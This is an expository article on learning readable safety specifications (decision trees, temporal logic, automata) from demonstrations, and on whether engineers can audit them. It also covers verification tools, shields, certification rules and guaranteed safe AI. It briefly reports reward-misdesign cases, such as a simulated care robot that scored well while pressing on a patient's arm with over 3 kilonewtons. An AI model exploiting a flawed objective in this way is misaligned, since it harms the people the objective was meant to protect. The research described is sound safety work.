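# Readable safety specifications learned from demonstrations, and whether engineers can audit and edit them

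## What a learned symbolic specification is

A learned symbolic specification is a precise statement of how a machine may or must behave. A computer program infers it from recordings of acceptable behaviour and writes it in a notation that people can read, such as a decision tree, a logical formula or a small state machine. Researchers in robotics, automated driving and reinforcement learning (the training of an agent through numerical rewards) use these specifications mainly as safety rules. For example, *EvoPlan* (2026) used driving logs to recover a rule to stop at red lights. It also recovered 17 rules from recordings of people steering robots along pavements, including one that requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times.

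A person can read that rule, dispute the 0.48 and type in another number. Most of the interest in these specifications comes from this ability, since nobody can do the same directly with a neural network's weights.

### Objectives that omit things, and rules that nobody can read

An engineer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning must supply a reward function, a formula that scores every step. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the highest total, so anything the formula omits is ignored. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. They could work out both totals for nine functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated how often a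 car could crash under each function and still outscore a parked car. For all nine, that rate was higher than the crash rate of drunk sixteen-year-old drivers, though one function came from a racing game. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, a method that corrects only the faults that appear in testing.

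The problem remains when a language model does the work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and revises the function based on the result. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In a walking task, a scripted humanoid that hopped facing backwards earned about as much reward as high-scoring trained ones.

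People who do a job well follow many rules that they never write down, so recordings of their work are a natural place to look for those rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods for doing this. Many of them train a neural network that takes a situation and an action and returns the probability that the action is permissible. The network may be accurate, but an engineer who wants to know why it returned 0.03 for a particular turn can only inspect its weights. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) cites this difficulty of interpretation, along with poor transfer to new settings, as the reason for learning logical formulas instead.

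### The basic terms

For a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse where people also work, the *state* at a given moment might consist of the robot's position and speed, the distance to the nearest person, and whether an alarm is sounding. The robot's *policy* is the rule or network that chooses its action in each state. A *trace* is the sequence of states or events in one run. A *demonstration* is a recorded run, by a person or a system, that someone treats as an example of acceptable behaviour. Some papers use "trace" and "demonstration" interchangeably, but traces also include the robot's own training runs, which are not assumed to show acceptable behaviour.

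A *specification* states precisely which behaviours are allowed or required. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines it mathematically. If S is the set of states and A the set of actions, a trace of length τ is an element of (S × A)^τ, and a specification is the subset of those traces that it accepts. Even with only ten states and four actions, there are 40⁵ traces of five steps, about 102 million, so people describe the subset with a formula or an automaton instead of listing it. Two specifications can be combined by intersecting their sets, which leaves the traces that satisfy both and doesn't require choosing weights, as adding two rewards would.

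A *constraint* is the part of a specification that forbids states, actions or sequences, regardless of what the task rewards. A *predicate* is a basic true-or-false statement about a state, such as "the nearest person is less than 2 metres away". Formulas consist of predicates joined by "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators described below, so they can only express distinctions that their predicates capture. For example, the learner cannot produce a rule about forklifts if no predicate refers to them.

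Constraints enter reinforcement learning through the *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The model has a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a separate cost C(s, a), and a budget α. The aim is a policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the runs that π produces, t counts the steps, and γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts later steps. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, obtain the cost from a learned formula in the simplest way: 1 when the robot violates it, 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 the second sum is then the average number of violations per run.

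A rule that reads as absolute can still allow violations, depending on its budget α. With α = 0, the constraint is hard. With α = 0.5, a policy may break the rule once in every two runs, or fifty times in one run out of a hundred. Both policies satisfy the constraint because they average 0.5 violations per run. An engineer who reads "never go fast near a person" without checking α doesn't know how many violations the learned constraint allows on average.

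### A rule about one moment

The warehouse robot should not go fast near a person. Call this the speed rule, and suppose that "near" means closer than 2 metres and "fast" means above 0.5 metres per second. As a decision tree it looks like this:

```
nearest person closer than 2 m?
├─ no:  allowed
└─ yes: speed above 0.5 m/s?
        ├─ no:  allowed
        └─ yes: forbidden
```

To use the tree, start at the top and follow the answers down to a verdict. Each path to a verdict is a group of conditions joined by "and", and the paths that share a verdict are alternatives joined by "or". Collecting the paths in this way gives *disjunctive normal form*, a formula written as "this group of conditions, or that group, or another". With d for the distance and v for the speed, the allowed situations are

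(d ≥ 2) or (d < 2 and v ≤ 0.5),

and the forbidden ones form a single group, (d < 2 and v > 0.5). Both formulas express the same rule. Which of them a learning method prints is a matter of convention, and the formulas of Baert and colleagues are true when the robot is in violation. A reader who expects the other convention will take every rule for its opposite.

### A rule that depends on the past

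After an alarm, the robot must not move until somebody has reset the system. Unlike the speed rule, this rule depends on past events, so no formula over the current state can express it. For example, the robot could be standing in aisle 4 with no alarm sounding in two different runs. In the first, no alarm has sounded all morning. In the second, an alarm sounded ten steps ago and stopped, but nobody has reset the system yet. Driving off is allowed in the first run and forbidden in the second, but position, speed, distances and sound are the same in both, so the state is the same and a cost C(s, a) must return the same number for driving off.

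The remedy is memory. Storing the entire history would work in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it, keeps only what the rule needs. The alarm rule needs three states:

| State before the step | What happens in the step | State after it |
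|---|---|---|
| Normal | no alarm, or an alarm and a reset together | Normal |
| Normal | alarm, no reset, robot still | Halted |
| Normal | alarm, no reset, robot moving | Violated |
| Halted | reset | Normal |
| Halted | no reset, robot still | Halted |
| Halted | no reset, robot moving | Violated |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

The automaton starts in Normal and accepts a trace that ends in Normal or Halted. Once the learner adds the automaton's state to the robot's own, the two situations in aisle 4 become different states, and a cost function on the enlarged state can assign them different values. Cho and colleagues use this construction to train policies under temporal rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a slightly larger case, in which a robot that steps in water must dry itself before it recharges. That rule needs two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is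 wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet.

Whether a rule needs memory depends on what the state records. If the warehouse had a warning lamp that stayed lit from the alarm to the reset, and the robot's state included the lamp, the alarm rule would simplify to "do not move while the lamp is lit", which a decision tree can represent. Whoever chooses the predicates therefore also decides, sometimes without noticing, which rules a given method can learn.

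*Temporal logic* expresses the same memory in operators. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, set out its two main forms for robots. Linear temporal logic, LTL, treats a run as a sequence of discrete steps. Reading from a given step of the run, its operators have these meanings:

- *Always*, written G φ: the statement φ holds now and at every later step.
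- *Eventually*, written F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- *Until*, written φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Always" turns a condition on single moments into a condition on whole traces, so the speed rule becomes G ¬(near ∧ fast), where ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". For the alarm rule the obvious attempt, with → for "if … then", is

G (alarm → (¬move U reset)).

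The attempt contains a trap. In everyday English, "wait here until I come back" does not promise that the speaker will come back. The logical "until" does require its second part to happen. A robot that stops at the alarm and stands still all night, because nobody comes to reset it, violates this formula although it did what the safety officer wanted. The right operator is *weak until*, written W, which Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, list among the common additions to the logic. It also accepts the case in which φ simply goes on holding:

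G (alarm → (¬move W reset)).

This formula accepts exactly the traces that the table accepts. Changing the single letter W to U alters one detail of the automaton, so a trace ending in Halted now counts as a failure.

Both versions share another fault, a practical one: a robot that is moving at the step in which the alarm sounds has already broken the rule, and real robots need time to brake. Signal temporal logic, STL, can state the allowance directly. It treats measured quantities that vary continuously, and its operators carry time intervals. F[0, 2] φ means that φ becomes true at some moment within the next 2 seconds, and G[0, 2] φ that it stays true throughout them. The formula

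G (alarm → G[1.5, 10] (v ≤ 0.01))

requires the robot to be practically motionless from 1.5 to 10 seconds after any alarm. The inner interval counts from the alarm, since that is the moment at which the inner part applies. STL also attaches a margin, called robustness, to each verdict. For the clearance rule in *EvoPlan* the margin is the smallest clearance in the run minus 0.48 metres, so a robot that never came closer than 0.60 metres passes by 0.12.

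Many learned formulas are harder to read than textbook ones. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote an example from the literature that has two alternatives. In the first, a coordinate z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 while a velocity stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. In the second, z does not stay below 1.69, and another coordinate, y, drops below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Every symbol has an exact meaning and the formula can be translated into English mechanically, but it is hard to tell from the translation what anyone was trying to achieve or avoid. Siu and colleagues observe that in papers that call such formulas interpretable, the word usually means that the numbers refer to something, and sometimes that the formula is not too large, but the papers don't state how large is too large.

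### How a specification differs from a copied policy or an inferred reward

A machine can also learn from demonstrations without a specification, most directly by copying the policy. A network learns to output, for each state, the action that the demonstrators took. It copies their tendency to keep to the left along with their halts after alarms, and does not separate required behavior from habit. As Liu and colleagues explain, a small departure from the demonstrated path can also start a cascade of further errors, and the copied policy transfers badly to an environment that responds differently. A specification states only the limits and leaves the choice of route open, so in principle the same one can apply to a robot with different motors or to another job in the same building.

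Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations. A reward can produce the same behaviour as a constraint in one setting and different behaviour in another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the short route to a goal earns 10 and crosses a certain tile, the detour earns 9, and the experts always take the detour. The tile may be off limits, or it may carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the short route's total to 8.5. Both explanations fit every demonstration. In a building where the detour is longer and earns only 8, an agent following the constraint still takes the detour, but an agent following the penalty crosses the tile because 8.5 is more than 8. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues produced a similar failure with a reward inferred by a standard algorithm. In their grid world, the agent avoided lava on its way to a charging tile. When they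 removed one of the charging tiles and left the reward unchanged, the best-scoring path led through the lava. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) cites the same brittleness as a reason to learn true-or-false task specifications.

The constraint is not always better than the penalty. If the only way to the goal crosses the tile, the constraint leaves the robot with no permitted route, whereas the penalty lets it cross for a lower reward. Which is better depends on why the experts avoided the tile. They may have known that the floor there was about to give way, or they may have disliked the noise, and the detour looks the same in both cases.

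True-or-false specifications cannot replace rewards altogether, because a goal such as "run as fast as possible" has no natural line between success and failure. The constrained decision process therefore keeps both, with a reward for the task and a constraint for the limits. Some learned automata also represent degrees of preference. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) learn probabilistic automata that represent how a user prefers to have a task done, and they enforce safety constraints given in advance throughout the learning.

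### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished *verification* from *validation*. NASA's systems engineering guidance sums up verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation, in the sense that matters for learned rules, checks that the specification itself captures what people want. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) notes that some writers divide validation into validation of the requirements and validation of the finished system. For a learned specification, validating the requirements comes first, because the specification takes the place of requirements that no one wrote.

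Verification does not test whether a specification is valid, as a slip in the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues shows. Their example robot has to patrol a building and avoid an epoxy floor. The formula they print for this ends in ¬G epoxy, which means "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy". A robot that drives across the floor on every round satisfies that clause as long as it leaves the floor at some point, so a verification tool would correctly pass it. The intended clause is G ¬epoxy, with the same two operators in the other order.

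Mistakes of this kind are common in software, where much of the recent work on the problem is done. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI agents audited 161 reference specifications for programming tasks, which serve as the correct answers, and flagged 80 of them at least once as having bugs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one in their tests, but accepted none of the inputs it was supposed to cover. These specifications start from descriptions in words rather than demonstrations, so the error rates do not carry over to robots, although the structure of the problem does. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, since the intention exists only in the user's head.

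Demonstrations supply part of the missing authority, because they record what competent people did. If a learned rule rejects a demonstration, either the rule is wrong or the demonstration was not acceptable. But a rule that accepts every demonstration may also accept a great deal that the demonstrators would never have done. The formula "true", for example, accepts every demonstration because it permits everything. Somebody has to examine the rule itself to find that kind of fault.

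### Three questions for the evidence

The case for learned symbolic specifications therefore depends on three separate matters of fact.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a learned specification matches what it is said to describe. This may be the demonstrator's intent or, when engineers extract rules from a trained network, the network's policy. A rule can match a policy perfectly even if the policy is bad.

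An *audit* is a person's examination of a learned specification to find where it departs from what is wanted. An audit requires more than *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's output by working through the model by hand. Someone may trace the alarm automaton through any run without a mistake and never ask whether a robot should stay halted when it is blocking a fire door. When Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge whether given formulas would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task, the average participant was right less than half the time.

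To correct the specification safely, people need a way to find out what an edit will do before the robot acts on it. Changing "2 metres" to "4 metres" in the speed rule takes a second, but in a narrow aisle the new rule may slow the robot to a crawl all day, or leave it too slow to clear the way for someone in a hurry.

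## What safety engineering gains from a readable specification

Engineers can benefit from writing safety rules as formulas even if nobody can read them. Given an exact rule, a program can search a robot's design for ways to break it, watch for violations while the robot runs, block the actions that would cause them, or count them during training. A ten-page formula is good enough for these uses. But people need to understand what a formula permits to judge whether it is the right rule, convince a certification authority, explain an accident or make a change, and they may fail at these tasks if they misread it.

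### Rules for a program to evaluate

*Model checking* is an exhaustive search for a run that breaks the rule. An engineer supplies a finite model of the system, which lists every state the system can be in and every step it can take from each state. The model checker pairs these states with the states of the rule's automaton and explores every pair reachable from the start.

Suppose a programmer makes the warehouse robot stand still while an alarm is sounding and drive whenever it is quiet. The alarm automaton begins in Normal. At the first step, the alarm sounds and the robot stands still, so the automaton moves to Halted. At the next step, the alarm has stopped and the robot drives off, but nobody has reset the system, so the automaton moves to Violated. The checker prints these two steps as a counterexample. If it had checked every reachable pair of model and automaton states without finding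 Violated, it would have proved that no run of the model breaks the rule. A model with 1,000 states gives at most 3,000 pairs, which are trivial to search, but two such robots have a million joint states and three have a billion.

The proof covers the model, so its value depends on how well the model matches the robot. The choice of logic matters too. According to Tumova and colleagues, verification is generally decidable for LTL, meaning some procedure always finishes with the right answer, but generally undecidable for STL, because STL describes continuous signals.

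*Runtime monitoring* evaluates the rule on a single run, often while the run is still going on, and needs no model of the system. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a software library that computes STL margins for robots and other computer-controlled machines. Take the rule "the distance stays above 2 metres over the next three seconds", written G[0, 3] (d > 2), with one reading per second:

| Time | Distance | Margin (distance minus 2 m) |
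|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | 3 m |
| 1 s | 3 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | 4 m | 2 m |

For "always", the robustness score is the smallest margin at any moment, here min(3, 1, 0.5, 2) = 0.5. A positive score means the run satisfied the rule, a negative score means it broke the rule, and a score of 0 is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). The size of the score is a safety margin in metres. The run would still have passed if every reading had been 0.4 metres shorter, so a sensor that overstated distances by that much would not have changed the verdict.

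The monitor cannot give this score at the start. After two readings, it can only establish that the score is at most 1, since later readings can lower the minimum but never raise it. A reading under 2 metres would show at once that the robot had violated the requirement. The score also covers only the moments when the sensor took a reading. If the robot and person can move towards or away from each other at up to 2 metres per second, they could have been as close as 1.75 metres between the readings of 3 and 2.5.

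The size of the score is harder to interpret when a formula mixes quantities such as distance and speed, because it depends on the choice of units. The speed rule holds if the person is at least 2 metres away *or* the robot moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and for "or" the score is the larger of the two margins. With the person 1.5 metres away and the robot moving at 0.4 metres per second, the margins are −0.5 and 0.1, so the score is 0.1. If the engineer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the score becomes 0.36, though its sign stays the same.

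A *shield* is a program that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks any that would break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield is useful in reinforcement learning because it lets the agent explore freely within the limits and stay safe while it learns.

A shield usually has to look ahead. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.875 metres to slow to 0.5 metres per second, the limit within 2 metres of a person, so it must start braking about 3.9 metres from someone standing still. A shield that intervened only at 2 metres, when the robot was about to break the rule, would be too late. To intervene in time, the shield needs a model of how the robot brakes and how people move. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement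 Learning* (2026) notes that most shields assume such knowledge and that engineers seldom have it. The paper instead estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and plans for the worst case within those ranges. It proves that the resulting shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under that worst case. The safety guarantee extends to the sampled system with high confidence.

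Some shields adjust probabilities instead of blocking actions. In a probabilistic logic shield, a logic program computes the probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a robot's policy might drive on with probability 0.6, slow down with 0.3 and stop with 0.1, where these actions are safe with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 1. The products are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.10, which add up to 0.49. Dividing each product by 0.49 gives new probabilities of about 0.24 for driving on, 0.55 for slowing down and 0.20 for stopping. The chance that the robot's next action is safe rises from 49% to 75%, which still leaves a 25% chance that it is unsafe.

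The least demanding use of a rule is as a penalty in training. The trainer can use the STL margin to give a graded penalty instead of a fixed one per violation. A neural network that scores situations could also supply this penalty, and could raise an alarm during a run. Model checkers and most shields need a rule that they can combine with a model of the system, so for them a formula or an automaton is an advantage even if it is unreadable.

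None of these tools checks whether the rule itself is correct. If a learner swapped its labels and produced a rule to stop at green lights, a shield would enforce that rule without reporting an error.

### Judgements that need a reader

In a 2024 follow-up to their experiment, Siu and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". If she is right, verification tools address the smaller part of the problem, and most of the safety benefit must come from people examining the requirements.

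The speed rule is an example of what such a person might find. In the decision tree, the branch for a nearby person checks only speed, so it allows a robot to creep forward at 0.4 metres per second until it touches someone. Perhaps no demonstrator did this, and no demonstration contradicts it. An attentive reader can see this gap in the tree before the robot moves.

After an accident, investigators would read the same branch to look for a missing condition. Suppose the robot has pinned a worker against a shelf at 0.4 metres per second. A program can check the recorded run against the rule. If every step satisfied the rule, the controller met its specification and the specification was at fault. If a step violated the rule, the investigators would examine the controller or the shield. A neural network's score for the moment of contact would not show which condition was missing.

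An engineer editing a specification has to find the clause responsible for a behavior and work out what else that clause affects. Reusing a rule for another task requires judging whether its predicates mean the same thing there.

### What standards and law require

Certification authorities also read specifications, and the standards they use depend on *traceability*, a documented link from each requirement to whatever fulfils it. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires links from system requirements to software requirements, from software requirements to source code, and from all of these to tests. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can also find code that serves no requirement. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to link each safety requirement to its source, its realisation in the design and its verification. Safety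 requirements must also be unambiguous and comprehensible.

Neural networks break this chain because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges the problem in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. It keeps requirements for the system as a whole, but for the learned parts it proposes "learning assurance", which focuses on the training data, the learning process and tests of how well the model generalises. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies the link between a system's declared operating conditions and its neural networks as a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the existing certification specifications inadequate for such systems.

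A learned formula would repair part of the traceability chain. Engineers could trace a shield or a monitor to the formula, and tests to each of its clauses. But the formula itself would trace back only to a set of recordings, whereas a conventional safety requirement is based on a hazard analysis, so somebody would still have to explain why people need 0.48 metres of clearance rather than 0.60.

Neither these standards nor EASA's guidance requires an interpretable model. EASA does call explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It says pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations suited to the operation in progress, while developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about the system's inner workings. Developers must identify these groups, describe what each needs to know, and document the methods that will provide it. EASA lists saliency maps,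 which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and other techniques for inspecting neural networks after training as suitable methods. For investigators, it mainly requires a record that lets them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. A developer can meet all of these objectives with an opaque model. EASA also observes that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit rules and facts.

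That guidance isn't binding, and its successors are still drafts. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. This matters because learned rules combine two traditions that the agency had treated separately. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency's replies are pending and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

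The EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model either. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures, but they must include information for explaining or interpreting individual outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions available interpretation tools, so the legislators evidently expected some models to need them.

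These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards for providers were late. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under the EU's harmonised safety legislation. The Act lists aircraft and road vehicles separately and applies to them mainly through the law of each sector.

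### Whether high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

Some researchers think that regulators should go further. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), a paper whose full title goes on to call for interpretable models in their place. She objects to training an opaque model and then explaining it with a simpler one. She argues that if the explanation matched the model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary, and if it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. She also criticizes saliency maps, showing that maps for one photograph of a dog look nearly the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute".

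Her other main claim, an empirical one, is that choosing an interpretable model often doesn't cause the loss of accuracy that people expect. She reports that when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of previous offences, simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well once the data have been carefully prepared. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Rudin therefore suggests a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. This proposal is more moderate than her title, because it would still allow a black box that performs better.

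In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London replied to the general demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium without knowing exactly why it stabilises mood. They rely on trials that show what the drugs do to patients. London argues that medical AI systems should be judged the same way, and that insisting on explanations could lead to avoidable deaths if the less explainable system makes better decisions. The history of medicine also shows that a plausible account of a mechanism is not evidence that a treatment works.

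The two positions conflict most where testing is weak. A drug trial measures the outcome that matters, in patients like those who will take the drug. A test on held-out records can miss a fault that the records share, as happened with a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Rare accidents are also hard to test for. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars crash fatally at a rate no higher than λ, a fleet must therefore drive about 3/λ miles without a fatal crash. For the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock put the distance at 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If the software then changes substantially, those miles may no longer count.

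Reading a rule takes less time than driving 275 million miles, but it helps only if readers notice the rule's faults. How well they do so is also a kind of performance, which researchers can test. Readers did poorly in the study by Siu and colleagues, which is evidence for London's position, at least for formulas in temporal logic.

With a learned specification, an opaque policy can also choose the actions while a readable rule limits them, though neither author focused mainly on this arrangement. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations doesn't apply when a shield enforces the rule, because the rule then determines what the robot may do. The objection still applies to a rule that engineers extract from a trained network to describe it, because someone who approves that rule has not approved the network if the network departs from it in 10% of cases.

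### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans for auditable specifications are for AI systems far more capable than a warehouse robot. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that developers give such systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on this approach in 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

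In this scheme, a small, trusted program can check the proof, even if another AI system wrote it. No such program can check the specification, so the guarantee is only as reliable as somebody's audit of the specification, and a stronger prover doesn't help. Learning the specification from human behaviour could save people from writing down everything they care about, but they would then have to audit a document that no person wrote.

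Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs are about symbols and that nobody can model a human body or a society precisely enough for a proof about harm to hold in the real world. Supporters can answer that a guarantee does not have to cover everything. Proving a bound on the voltage in a power grid, for example, requires a model of the grid, not of society.

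Shields already combine a world model, a specification and a verifier on a small scale, so their progress gives some indication of how far the larger plan has come. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the theory is well developed but that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom applied it, and lists the need to build a symbolic model of the environment as one barrier. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a 2025 seminar of software engineers and formal methods researchers, Chechik, Kang and colleagues conclude that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to check that it reflects a user's intent.

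## Safety rules learned as decision trees and logic programs

A program that learns a decision tree normally needs examples of every output the tree can give. To learn the warehouse speed rule, it would need recordings of robots passing people slowly and of robots passing them too fast. Demonstrations show only acceptable behavior. Dangerous runs are rare in ordinary recordings, and staging them would be dangerous.

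*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (Müller, Böcking and Färber, 2022) gets around this with a decision tree that sorts states by the expert's next action. A path in the tree becomes a rule if it covers enough states and the expert took the same action in nearly all of them. One test required 0.5% of all states and 95% agreement. A safety layer then replaces any action that departs from a rule. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an agent that acted at random scored between 8 and 95. With the full set of rules, it sometimes matched the expert, and even in its sharp dips it scored about 167. But these rules have the same weakness as a copied policy. They describe what the expert usually did, so an agent that brakes a moment earlier than the expert violates them.

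*A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation* (Itani, Lecron and Fortemps, 2018) presents a decision tree that needs only one class of examples. The tree draws boxes around the data and treats everything outside them as an outlier. Baert and colleagues use it to learn constraints by drawing the boxes around what experts did and forbidding everything else.

### Drawing boxes around the demonstrations

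The program first turns each recorded moment into a list of numbers, called features, such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. For each feature it then estimates how densely the recorded values lie along the scale. It does so with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bell curve on every recorded value and adds the curves up:

f(z) = (1/nh) Σ K((z − xᵢ)/h), with K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π).

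Here x₁ to xₙ are the recorded values, and h sets the width of the bells. Where many values lie close together, the total is high. In the version by Itani and colleagues, the program then cuts the scale into intervals:

1. It removes the parts of the scale where the curve is below a small fraction of its highest peak, for example 5%.
2. It splits an interval in two if the curve dips deeply enough inside it, for example to half the height of the lower neighbouring peak.
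3. It discards any interval that holds too few recordings. Itani and colleagues see no reason to set this limit above about 2%.
4. It shrinks each remaining interval to the lowest and highest recorded values inside it.

To decide which feature to split on, the program assumes there are as many outliers as recordings, spread evenly over the current box. It looks for intervals that hold many recordings and few imaginary outliers. If an interval covers a fifth of the range and contains all 100 recordings, it also contains 20 imaginary outliers, so its impurity is 100 × 20 / (100 + 20), or about 17. If it covered four-fifths of the range, its impurity would be about 44. The program takes the purest split, repeats the procedure inside each interval with the other features, and stops when further splits add nothing. Each path down the finished tree defines a box, with one interval for each feature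 on the path.

Steps 1 and 3 are designed to discard rare values, which helps when a demonstrator makes occasional mistakes. However, an emergency stop is also rare, and the program cannot distinguish a rare mistake from a rare correct response.

### From boxes to a formula and a cost

Baert and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that travels across a square room from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). A forbidden area lies across the direct route, so the experts drive along the bottom of the room and then up the right-hand side. The tree encloses their paths in two boxes:

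```
x from 0.1 to 0.7:  y from 0.1 to 0.3
x from 0.7 to 0.9:  y from 0.1 to 0.9
```

The formula describes the violations, which are all the positions outside the boxes, in six clauses joined by "or":

```
x < 0.1
x > 0.9
0.1 < x < 0.7  and  y < 0.1
0.1 < x < 0.7  and  y > 0.3
0.7 < x < 0.9  and  y < 0.1
0.7 < x < 0.9  and  y > 0.9
```

The paper also gives a general recipe for extracting such a formula from any tree, but the recipe contains a slip. At a branching, it forbids positions outside at least one of the intervals, when it should forbid only positions outside all of them. Applied literally to this example, it forbids every x except 0.7, because any other x is outside at least one of the two intervals. The six clauses above are correct, so the software presumably is too. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025), a doctoral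 thesis that includes the paper as a chapter, repeats the slip.

Baert and colleagues then train the robot on the formula's 0/1 cost with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part puts a price λ on violations, so that the algorithm maximises

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − α),

where J_r is the policy's expected reward, J_c its expected cost and α the budget. While the cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises λ, and when the cost falls below the budget it lowers λ again. A shortcut that earns 3 extra points of reward and causes two violations is worth taking as long as λ is below 1.5.

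During training, the program counts how often it evaluates each clause and how often the robot violates it. Afterwards it deletes clauses whose ratio of violations to evaluations is below a threshold, which was 0.001 for the formulas in the paper. The reasoning is that an agent in pursuit of reward will keep running into a real constraint, since the experts must have had a reason to avoid a place where they could have earned more. A clause that the agent hardly ever violates probably covers a region that nobody had any reason to enter. In the example only one clause survives:

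0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3.

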